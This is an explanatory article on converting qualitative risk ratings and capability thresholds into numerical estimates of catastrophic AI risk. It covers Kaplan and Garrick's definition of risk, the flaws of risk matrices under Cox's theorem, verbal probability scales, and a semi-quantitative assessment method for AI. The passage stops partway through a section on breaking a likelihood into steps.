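# Turning qualitative risk ratings into quantitative estimates of catastrophic AI risk

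## What do ratings, capability thresholds and numerical estimates each say?

Quantitative risk estimation means putting numbers on how probable a harm is, how often it happens, and how much money or how many lives would be lost. Nuclear engineers first did this on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, when they broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and gave each one a probability. The practice is still new in artificial intelligence. AI developers and the governments that regulate them worry about large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, but they mostly describe these dangers with ordered ratings ("low", "high", "critical") or by naming an ability that would call for extra safeguards if a model had it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus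 on the state of the art in modelling AI risk.

Many companies keep their risks in a risk register, a list with a rating or estimate, an owner and a planned response for each. Here is an invented entry:

> Criminals use an AI model to extort a mid-sized company. Likelihood: unlikely. Impact: severe.

Two managers can both agree that such an extortion is "unlikely" and mean very different things. (The figures for this company, here and below, are invented too.) Suppose one takes "unlikely" to mean a 2% chance in the coming year. If that chance never changes, the company has about a one-in-three chance of at least one such extortion over twenty years, so a colleague thinking of the longer period could reasonably choose a stronger word. It is also unclear whether the rating covers one company or the whole country. If 20,000 similar companies each face the same 2% chance, about 400 of them will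 suffer an extortion in a typical year, and it is nearly certain that at least one will.

"Severe" is also vague. It might mean a $500,000 ransom or $50 million in lost production, and a loss that one firm could absorb would bankrupt another. The entry also doesn't specify how much of the risk comes from the AI model. Criminals extorted companies long before language models existed, so part of that 2% is baseline risk, the risk without help from the AI system. The rest is uplift, the change in risk that comes from access to the system.

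### Likelihood, loss and risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that writers on AI still draw on. They argued that to ask about a risk is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it does, and the risk is the set of all such triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. The register entry is one such triplet, with adjectives in place of numbers for the probability and the damage.

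Likelihood can mean a frequency or a probability. A frequency is a count over repeated trials or over time, such as 400 extortions a year across the country. A probability, as Kaplan and Garrick use the word, is a degree of confidence, so it can also apply to something that will happen once or never. By their definition, someone who gives the extortion a probability of 2% is exactly as confident that it will happen as that they would draw a coupon numbered 20 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. The difference is clearest when events are common. A bank may face an average frequency of three attempts a year, but its probability of at least one attempt in a year is about 95% (if the attempts arrive independently) and can never exceed 100%.

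Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, thought the most useful format was a probability distribution over an unknown frequency. For example, the company's security chief might be 90% confident that firms of this kind suffer such an extortion between once every 200 years and once every 20 years.

Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario happens. It needs a unit, such as dollars, deaths or days without production, and sometimes more than one, which is why Kaplan and Garrick let x stand for a list of different damages. Multiplying each possible loss by its annual probability and adding the results gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run. A 2% annual chance of losing $5 million and a one-in-10,000 annual chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but the company could plan for the smaller loss and would not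 survive the larger. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They replaced the single figure with a curve, now usually called a loss exceedance curve, that gives the probability of losing each amount or more.

### Chance and ignorance

Someone who estimates a 2% chance of the extortion is uncertain in two ways. One is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation. Even if the company knew the true rate was one in 50 years, nobody could tell whether the extortion would happen this year. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The company does not know the true rate, and it could be one in 500 years. In its guidance on reactor risk assessments, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. An analyst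 may have used the wrong value for a parameter, used the wrong model, or left something out.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends partly on the analyst. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. In practice, the two are mixed. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but engineers know their statistics only from past records, so more data would improve their description of the randomness.

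Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out that epistemic uncertainty can correlate events that would otherwise be independent. If the 2% is too low because the analyst underrated how well the AI model writes intrusion code, it is too low for all 20,000 companies at once. The country might then see 4,000 extortions in a year instead of the 400 it had planned for, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce.

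Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from ignorance. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute this ignorance to short historical records, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers make them, which is by training them on huge amounts of data instead of assembling them from parts whose function is known. They expect the ignorance to last as long as developers keep building models this way.

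### Three statements about one danger

A manager who rates the extortion "high" has only ranked it above the risks rated "medium". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. "Low, medium, high" is an ordinal scale even if the ratings are numbered 1, 2, 3, because 1, 10, 500 would give the same order. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and equal ratios on it mean the same thing everywhere, so its numbers can only be multiplied by a constant, as when converting inches to feet. Dollars lost, people killed and attacks per year are all ratio quantities, so it makes sense to say that one attack killed twice as many people as another, whereas the ratings "high" and "medium" don't show how much larger one risk is than the other.

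The same property can be measured on an ordinal scale or a ratio scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the Mohs scale of hardness ranks materials by which scratch which, whereas the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale. Similarly, a risk rating is ordinal because of how people arrive at it, and nothing about the risk itself rules out measuring it as a quantity. Statisticians have long argued over how strictly to apply Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore decades of progress in data analysis, and Stevens himself granted that averaging ranks, though improper, often gave fruitful results. But an order alone doesn't show how far apart two risks are, and this is the first problem with risk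 matrices, the grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will take specified measures. For the extortion case, the threshold might be that the model can break into a company's network and encrypt its files without human help. Testers can check this by experiment before the model is released, and a second team can repeat the test. But the threshold doesn't specify who would carry out the extortion, who the victims would be or how much money they would lose.

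A risk estimate for the same danger would be "a 2% chance per year that AI-assisted extortion costs this company more than $5 million". Jackson and colleagues want a risk model to give estimates in this form, as the probability of exceeding a given level of harm within a given time. A risk model is an explicit description of how a hazard leads to harm, with a number or distribution for each step. The estimate specifies the victim, the period and the size of the loss, so data from enough companies over enough years could show it to be wrong. It also looks more certain than a word does, whatever the evidence behind it. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, warn that people give too much weight to figures merely because they seem precise.

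### Why a capability is a source of risk and not a measure of it

Kaplan and Garrick used an ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, or source of danger, to everyone, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. An AI model that can break into networks is likewise a hazard, and Touzet and colleagues accordingly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output.

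For criminals to extort a company with a model's help, they have to want the money, get hold of the model, get past its safeguards, pick that company and break in, and the company has to lack the backups that would let it refuse to pay. Any of these can change while the model's ability stays the same. A model that never leaves the developer's own computers adds almost nothing to the risk. The same model with a million users may add a great deal, though less once most companies keep offline copies of their files. Jackson and colleagues conclude that an assessment that leaves out attackers and defences can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Such an assessment also doesn't show whether a developer's precautions are in proportion to the danger.

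Capability tests are still useful, and a negative result is often more informative than a positive one. If a model cannot perform a task at all, and the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability, then the model adds very little to the risk from any path that requires it. After a positive result, most of the work of estimating the risk remains.

### What "catastrophic" means

California has given the word a legal meaning. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or in property damage or losses above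 $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

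Summaries tend to leave out part of the test. Jackson and colleagues describe it as more than 50 deaths, although 51 serious injuries and no deaths would also meet it.

The extortion in the register probably falls outside the definition, both because criminals are directing the model and because a mid-sized company can hardly lose $1 billion. Yet 400 extortions a year at $5 million each cost the country $2 billion, twice the statutory threshold. A severity threshold set per incident therefore covers different risks from one set per year.

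The cutoff for a catastrophe is a choice, and legislators changed it. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed in 2025, set it at more than 100 people. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic" loosely for harms such as several million deaths, tens of thousands of times the Californian figure. An estimate such as "a 1% chance of catastrophe" therefore means very little unless its author specifies a number of deaths or dollars and a time period.

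SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a figure for severity but no probability or time period. Its phrase "foreseeable and material" is a qualitative rating. The law also requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. As the law is worded, a developer could comply without ever stating how likely a model that reaches one of those thresholds is to lead to harm of that severity.

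### Why rare, very large harms resist numbers

Kaplan illustrated the difficulty with an example about laboratory mice. Suppose 100 mice receive a low dose of some substance and none falls ill. The experimenter can be confident that the dose does not sicken one mouse in ten, because at that rate the chance of no illness would be less than one in 30,000. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of no illness is 90%, and if it is one in 10,000, the chance is 99%. Because these two probabilities are so close, the experimenter would need thousands of mice to tell the two rates apart.

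Societies get far fewer trials. Four years without a $1 billion AI incident would have a probability of 96% if the true chance were 1% a year and 99.6% if it were 0.1%. Such a record would therefore be almost no help in choosing between the two estimates, although their expected losses differ by a factor of ten ($10 million a year against $1 million). And while the mice are roughly repeats of one experiment, the years are not, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that such improvements can shift the probabilities suddenly.

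Some kinds of loss are also hard to estimate because they have a heavy tail, meaning that the largest cases are many times the typical one but not rare enough to ignore. The country in the earlier example, with 400 extortions and $2 billion in losses a year, might also face a one-in-50 annual chance that criminals attack thousands of firms through a shared software supplier, at a cost of $200 billion. The expected loss from that scenario would be $4 billion a year, twice the loss from all the ordinary extortions combined, but in 49 years out of 50 the loss records would include no such attack.

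A list of scenarios can also leave out ones nobody has thought of. In a later conference paper for IAPSAM, an association of specialists in probabilistic safety assessment, Garrick named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. Kaplan and Garrick's answer in 1981 was to add an "other" entry to the list and ask what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. Engineers can draw up a long list of scenarios for a reactor from the plant's design, but general-purpose AI models have no such design to work from, and "other" may well be one of the larger entries.

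## Why can rating scores not be treated as measurements?

Many companies number the ratings in their risk registers, often from 1 to 5, and multiply likelihood by severity to score each risk. At a hypothetical company, a data leak has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5, so it scores 10. A fraud has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, so it scores 12 and ranks first. Then a new risk manager changes the top severity rating from 5 to 10, to make clear how bad it is. The leak now scores 20 and ranks above the fraud, which still scores 12, although neither risk has changed.

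The manager broke no rule, because the ratings are ordinal and the new labels keep their order. Comparing two risks by the product of their ratings is therefore meaningful only if every set of labels that keeps the order gives the same result. This always happens when one risk has the higher rating for both likelihood and severity. If risks fall in each cell of a five-by-five grid equally often, this is true of 32% of pairs. In another 32%, one risk is more likely and the other more severe, as with the leak and the fraud, so the choice of labels determines which risk has the larger product.

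Some companies number their scales in the opposite direction, with 1 for the worst. On that scale the leak scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the fraud 3 × 2 = 6, and since a lower score is now worse, the leak ranks first. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry and found that five used 1 for the worst, while the rest used higher numbers for worse ratings, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT.

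Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss, and multiplying their scores would work too if a score of 4 stood for twice as much as a score of 2. But on most risk scales, each step up multiplies the quantity. If each step means ten times as much, the scores are in effect logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The leak and the fraud both add up to 7, so on such a scale they have roughly the same expected loss, and the gap between their products, 10 and 12, doesn't reflect a difference in risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes how ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, adds its ranks.

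Failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product or process can go wrong, multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection into a "risk priority number". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on quality checks in radiation treatment, relies on these numbers but concedes that statements such as "twice the risk" "lack formal validity", that averaging several raters' scores is unjustified, and that many different combinations give the same number. Even a five-by-five grid of likelihood and severity has only 14 different products across its 25 cells. A score of 4 may be a rare and serious harm (1 × 4) or a common and mild one (4 × 1).

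### What Cox proved

A company can avoid the arithmetic by colouring each cell of the grid green for low, yellow for medium or red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this doesn't remove the errors. Cox assumed that every risk has a probability and a consequence whose product is its true size, then examined how well a coloured grid could reproduce the risks' true order.

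A risk matrix cannot fully rank risks by size, meaning probability multiplied by consequence. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, gives a geometrical reason. When probability and consequence are each plotted from 0 to 1, all the risks of one size lie on a downward-sloping curve, which cuts across the horizontal and vertical edges of the cells. Suppose the boundary between two severity bands is at 0.5. A risk with probability 0.95 and consequence 0.49 has a product of 0.47. Another, with probability 0.55 and consequence 0.51, has a product of 0.28 and gets the higher severity rating, though it is 40% smaller.

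Cox therefore settled for three weaker conditions:

- Every red risk is larger than every green one ("weak consistency").
- A small rise in probability and consequence never takes a risk straight from green to red ("betweenness").
- Cells that contain risks of the same size have the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green ("consistent colouring").

Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid in three colours meets these requirements. The least likely row and the least severe column must be green, the top right cell must be red, and the other three cells must be yellow. A four-by-four grid also has only one solution, with four red cells in the top right corner.

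The theorem creates a problem for rating catastrophes because it makes every harm in the least likely row green, however severe. That row extends down to a probability of zero, so it contains risks of almost no size. A cautious company might color the "very unlikely, catastrophic" cell red, but then some of its red risks would be smaller than some of its green ones. Leaving the cell green is no safer. Cox's severity scale stops at 1, but a band called "catastrophic" often has no upper end, so a green risk in that cell could be larger than a red risk elsewhere.

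Even a consistent grid can show which of two risks is larger for only a small share of pairs. If risks are spread evenly over the three-by-three grid and a manager sees only the colours, the manager can be sure which risk is larger only when one is red and the other green. About 12% of pairs meet this condition. For typical matrices, Cox put the share of pairs that can be compared correctly and unambiguously at less than 10%.

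Part of the reason is that very different risks get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel give the example of a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. It rates a $20 million loss the same as a $50 billion loss, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout. If an AI developer started its top band at California's statutory threshold, 51 serious injuries and several million deaths would get the same severity rating.

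Cox also objects that the inputs to the ratings are ambiguous. When a harm could turn out small or large, the method doesn't specify which outcome to rate, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Koessler and Schuett point out that ratings also depend on how finely someone describes a risk. If a company splits "extortion" in its risk register into ten entries, one for each way into its network, each entry will be less likely than the original, and all ten may be green even though the total danger is the same.

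### A grid that does worse than guessing

Cox's most damaging example needs only a two-by-two grid, cut at 0.5 on both axes. A risk that is high on both counts as high, one that is low on both counts as low, and the rest are medium. Suppose that probability and consequence always add up to 0.75, so that the likelier a harm is, the milder it is. Here are four such risks:

| Probability | Consequence | Product | Rating |
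|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |

The first risk has a higher rating than the third but is only a quarter of its size. Along this line, every medium risk has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125. The grid is therefore wrong whenever it ranks one risk above another, which is worse than ranking them by coin toss and being right half the time.

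The result depends on the negative correlation between probability and consequence. If the two rose together, from unlikely and mild to likely and severe, the same grid would put the risks in the right order. But Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect negative correlation in many, if not most, of the settings where people use matrices, because organisations have worked to make the most severe harms rare. AI misuse probably follows the same pattern, since people use AI to write fraudulent emails every day but no one has so far used it to engineer a pandemic.

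Reversals can also occur in less special cases. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated by a US military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill is negligible and a 10-pound spill is not, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the second.

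### How often matrices mislead in practice

Cox's results are mathematical and hold for any matrix that meets their assumptions. They don't show how often real registers contain the risks that cause problems or how people use the ratings, and the evidence on both points is much weaker.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's example requires. The ratings also showed range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 all placed in the "low" category. But every medium risk was larger than every low one. The researchers could produce a reversal only by adding invented infections, generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data.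 The study can't show how common reversals are elsewhere, because it covered only 12 infections and the researchers assigned the severities by judgement.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found worse problems in the oil industry's matrices. Most of the papers they examined had inconsistently coloured grids, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Small changes to the boundaries between bands could greatly alter which risks ranked highest. The three also looked for published studies showing that matrices improve decisions and found none. A method that international standards recommend ought to have some evidence in its favour, though the lack of such studies doesn't show that matrices make decisions worse.

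The best evidence about users comes from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix of flood risks answered 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, and people who read a short text answered 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the researchers told everyone that each step on the scales meant a fivefold increase. People got 7.6 answers right when the steps were labelled 1 to 5, and 10.4 when they were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Many people seem to have read 1 to 5 as equal steps, even after being told otherwise. Few participants had used risk matrices before, so professionals may do better.

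Colour can also distort choices. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet on this research, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference.

Critics of scoring often mix mathematical problems with psychological ones. *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) argued against all the common ways of scoring risks by judgement. Vatanpour and colleagues note that it took from Cox only the points about range compression and lost resolution. Krisper lists 24 problems that arise at stages from choosing the factors to making the final decision, and concludes that companies should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. But replacing words with numbers would remove only some of these problems, such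 as undefined arithmetic and range compression, which come from ordinal scales. Krisper grants that quantitative analysts can also overlook a factor or wait years to learn whether they were right. Human bias and inconsistency, which are also on the list, would affect someone estimating a probability just as they affect someone choosing a rating.

### What the defence answers

Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends risk matrices mainly as an aid to workshops. Talbot thinks the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and that they direct decision-makers to the highest-priority risks. In a later article, Talbot agrees with most of the critics' points but objects that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't reflect how matrices are used in practice. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to companies trying to build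 artificial general intelligence, partly because a matrix lets them compare catastrophic AI risks with their other risks. A defender can add that no coarse tool ranks every pair of risks correctly.

This last argument addresses the complaint about poor resolution. A company sorting 200 risks into three piles doesn't need to know which of two yellow risks is larger, and it can tolerate some mistakes near the boundaries.

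Rating scores can also fail as a screening tool, where a company drops the risks rated low and studies the rest. Screening works only if the discarded risks are the small ones, and in Cox's two-by-two example they are the largest. A grid that met Cox's conditions would at least never colour a risk green if it was larger than a red one, but most of the oil industry's grids didn't meet them. Screening is more dangerous for catastrophic AI risks, because a very unlikely harm can still be the largest risk in the register.

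Cox's theorem doesn't count against using ratings for discussion, which involves no arithmetic. But the ambiguity of ratings does, because people in a workshop can agree on a rating without noticing that they disagree about the risk. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when oil industry practitioners said matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, Bratvold answered that using them meant "we are having the wrong conversation". An article from Wolters Kluwer suggests mapping out possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work, instead of spending time wondering whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

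None of these arguments justifies multiplying scores or setting budgets by colour. To spend money well, a company has to know what each precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, and the grid shows neither. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as long as people use them only to inform decisions. That seems right for a first conversation about a long list of risks, but a matrix gives a company no way to add risks up or compare them with a limit.

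### What a conversion has to add

A company that wants numbers has to add information that its ratings don't contain. Each band needs a lower and an upper limit, in a stated unit, over a stated period and for a stated population. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example in which one likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year on one site, and one severity band runs from 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries. These bands are coarse, each spanning a factor of ten, but they can be multiplied and the result won't depend on how they are labelled. The least likely band needs a lower limit so that it doesn't extend to zero, and the top severity band needs an upper limit or some description of how large its losses can get.

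The company also has to record how sure the rater was. Krisper notes that a rating cannot express a judgement that spans several bands or covers only a small part of one. The company also has to state how likelihood and severity are related, because a single severity rating for extortion does not show that small ransoms are probably much more common than ruinous ones.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes using probabilistic forecasts of the severity of a hazard or its impact to determine the colour of a weather warning. A company starting from an old risk register has to work in the other direction, from ratings to numbers. It should return to the original likelihood and severity ratings and the reasons for them, because a score of 4 doesn't show whether the harm was rare and serious or common and mild.

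## How can a rating be given a numerical range?

The quickest way to convert "unlikely" into a number is to look it up in a table that assigns a range to each probability term. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists use such tables, and a company could adopt one in an afternoon. But different tables give the same term different ranges, and they are little help with very rare events.

### Words of probability

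In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put the chance at about 65%. This shocked the official, who had understood the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

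Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but this made finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers instead and used only five steps between impossible and certain: "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5 points), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probable" (75%, give or take 12) and "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6). They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues laughed at the table, another complained of "bogus precision", and Kent gave up trying to make it official. But David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions.

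The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US intelligence analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of seven terms, each with a probability range. The terms run from "almost no chance" or "remote" (1–5%) to "almost certain" or "nearly certain" (95–99%). Analysts also may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers could confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is.

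The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its likelihood terms with overlapping ranges. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define "likely" as 66–100%, so something almost certain is also "likely", and they allow the boundaries to be "fuzzy". They prefer a range such as 90–95%, without a likelihood term, when report authors know enough to give one. They also tell report authors not to write "about as likely as not" (33–66%) when they don't know. Companies could benefit from the same warning, since a rater with no information may well choose the middle of the scale.

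| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Lowest term above impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 20–40% | 63–87% | 2–12% |
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | 55–80% | 1–5% |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% | 0–1% |

Kent accepted "unlikely" and "likely" as synonyms for "probably not" and "probable". Other organisations use different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO.

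A 10% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" on the American ICD 203 scale and "almost certainly not" on Kent's. The manager in the earlier example used "unlikely" for a 2% chance of extortion, which is "remote" under ICD 203. If the company used ICD 203 to convert the manager's "unlikely" into a number, its estimate would rise from 2% to at least 20%.

The low end of these scales causes more trouble for catastrophic risks. An annual chance of one in 200 and an annual chance of one in 200,000 are both "exceptionally unlikely" by the IPCC's definition, and ICD 203 has no term for either. Both scales were designed for judgements about wars and temperatures, where the difference between 30% and 70% matters most.

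### What readers make of the words

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers will interpret its terms as defined. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people what probabilities the IPCC had meant in sentences from its 2007 report. The answers often differed from the official definitions, even when people could see them. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and concludes that giving readers the definitions made their interpretations only slightly more consistent with the scale. Some readers ranked the terms in a different order.

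In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples in 24 countries, using 17 languages. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reuses the data, reports that participants read eight IPCC sentences, two each for "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability it was meant to convey. Their estimates for both the low and the high probabilities were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions.

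Printing the numerical range beside the word in the sentence worked better. It brought people's estimates closer to the definitions, and they distinguished the terms more clearly. A company should therefore write "unlikely (1–10% a year)" in the register entry instead of relying on a key at the back. In proposals to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) also suggested treating each word's range as a default that authors may narrow. If "likely" means 60–85% by default, an author with better evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

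Wintle and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that interpretations of ambiguous probability words are particularly sensitive to context, including how severe or memorable the consequences are. "Unlikely" may therefore mean one probability for a minor fraud and another for a pandemic, which undermines a risk register that rates likelihood and severity separately.

Converting an old register without consulting the original raters is therefore risky. A colleague who guesses what someone else meant by "very unlikely" will probably choose too high a number, and two colleagues may choose very different ones, as members of Kent's board did. It is safer to ask the original raters for a probability and their reasons before they see the bands. MOD guidance warns that experts who know the layout of a risk matrix may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from management.

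### Bands a factor of ten wide

A semi-quantitative estimate gives a numerical band instead of a single figure. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to general-purpose AI, with much lower probabilities than the verbal scales cover. In the method's spreadsheet, assessors describe how an AI system might cause harm, then choose likelihood and severity levels for each scenario.

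Likelihood levels 1 to 8 are each a factor of ten wide. Level 8 runs from one in 10 to certainty, level 7 from one in 100 to one in 10, and so on down to level 1, which starts at one in 100 million. The probabilities refer to an assessment period that the assessors set in advance, such as one year or five. Level 0 is for harms that are provably impossible or less likely than one in a trillion. (Anything between one in 100 million and one in a trillion has no level, apparently by oversight.)

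The six severity levels get wider as the harm grows. Their boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and rounding the results to numbers of deaths. Each level also has thresholds for other harms, such as financial damage and lost jobs. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this accelerating scale because harm from AI can cascade from local incidents to global ones. The spreadsheet then looks up each combination in a table of risk levels from 0 to 9:

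| Likelihood in the period | 1: 1+ deaths or $10M+ | 2: 20+ deaths or $200M+ | 3: 700+ deaths or $7B+ | 4: 40,000+ deaths or $40B+ | 5: 3.5M+ deaths or $35T+ | 6: 500M+ deaths or $400T+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: over 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: over 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: over 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
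| 4: over 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: over 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: over 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: over 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company with the extortion entry defines "unlikely" as a 1–10% chance per year and "severe" as a loss of $10 million to $100 million (both ranges are invented). The likelihood is then level 7 and the severity is level 1, so the risk level is 4. Wisakanto and colleagues call severity level 1 "marginal but non-trivial". That is a fair description for society, but the loss might bankrupt the company, so a company using the method for its own register would need its own severity scale. Even the smallest catastrophe under California's SB 53, with 51 deaths, would only reach severity level 2.

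The table handles rare catastrophes better than the coloured grids that Cox studied, where every harm in the least likely row had to be green. In the table, a one-in-50-million chance of killing 500 million people gets a risk level of 6, the same as a 5% chance of killing 1,000. It can rate them equally because every likelihood level except 0 has a lower limit above zero.

But the risk levels are themselves an ordinal rating, and they group very different expected losses together. Under the table's dollar thresholds, a level 4 risk could have an expected loss between $40,000 and $3.5 billion per assessment period. If the chance of extortion rose from 5% to 50%, its risk level would still be 4. A company that has chosen numerical bands should keep them and use the risk level only for sorting.

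Assessors also get reference examples for each level to make tiny probabilities easier to imagine, but several are assigned to the wrong level. Seven heads in a row, an example for level 7, has a probability of 0.8%, which is slightly too low for that level. Rolling a double six three times in a row is an example for level 6, but its probability of about one in 47,000 belongs in level 4. Two poker hands, four of a kind and a straight flush, should be swapped. The severity table also contains errors, such as requiring 12 million people to lose their jobs for level 4 but only 15,000 for level 5. These errors matter because assessors compare their own scenarios with the examples, and PRA for AI, the project's website, lists anchoring on predefined categories and examples among the method's weaknesses.

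### Breaking a likelihood into steps

Few people have any feeling for whether an AI-assisted attack has a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to split a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Their simplified example has three factors:

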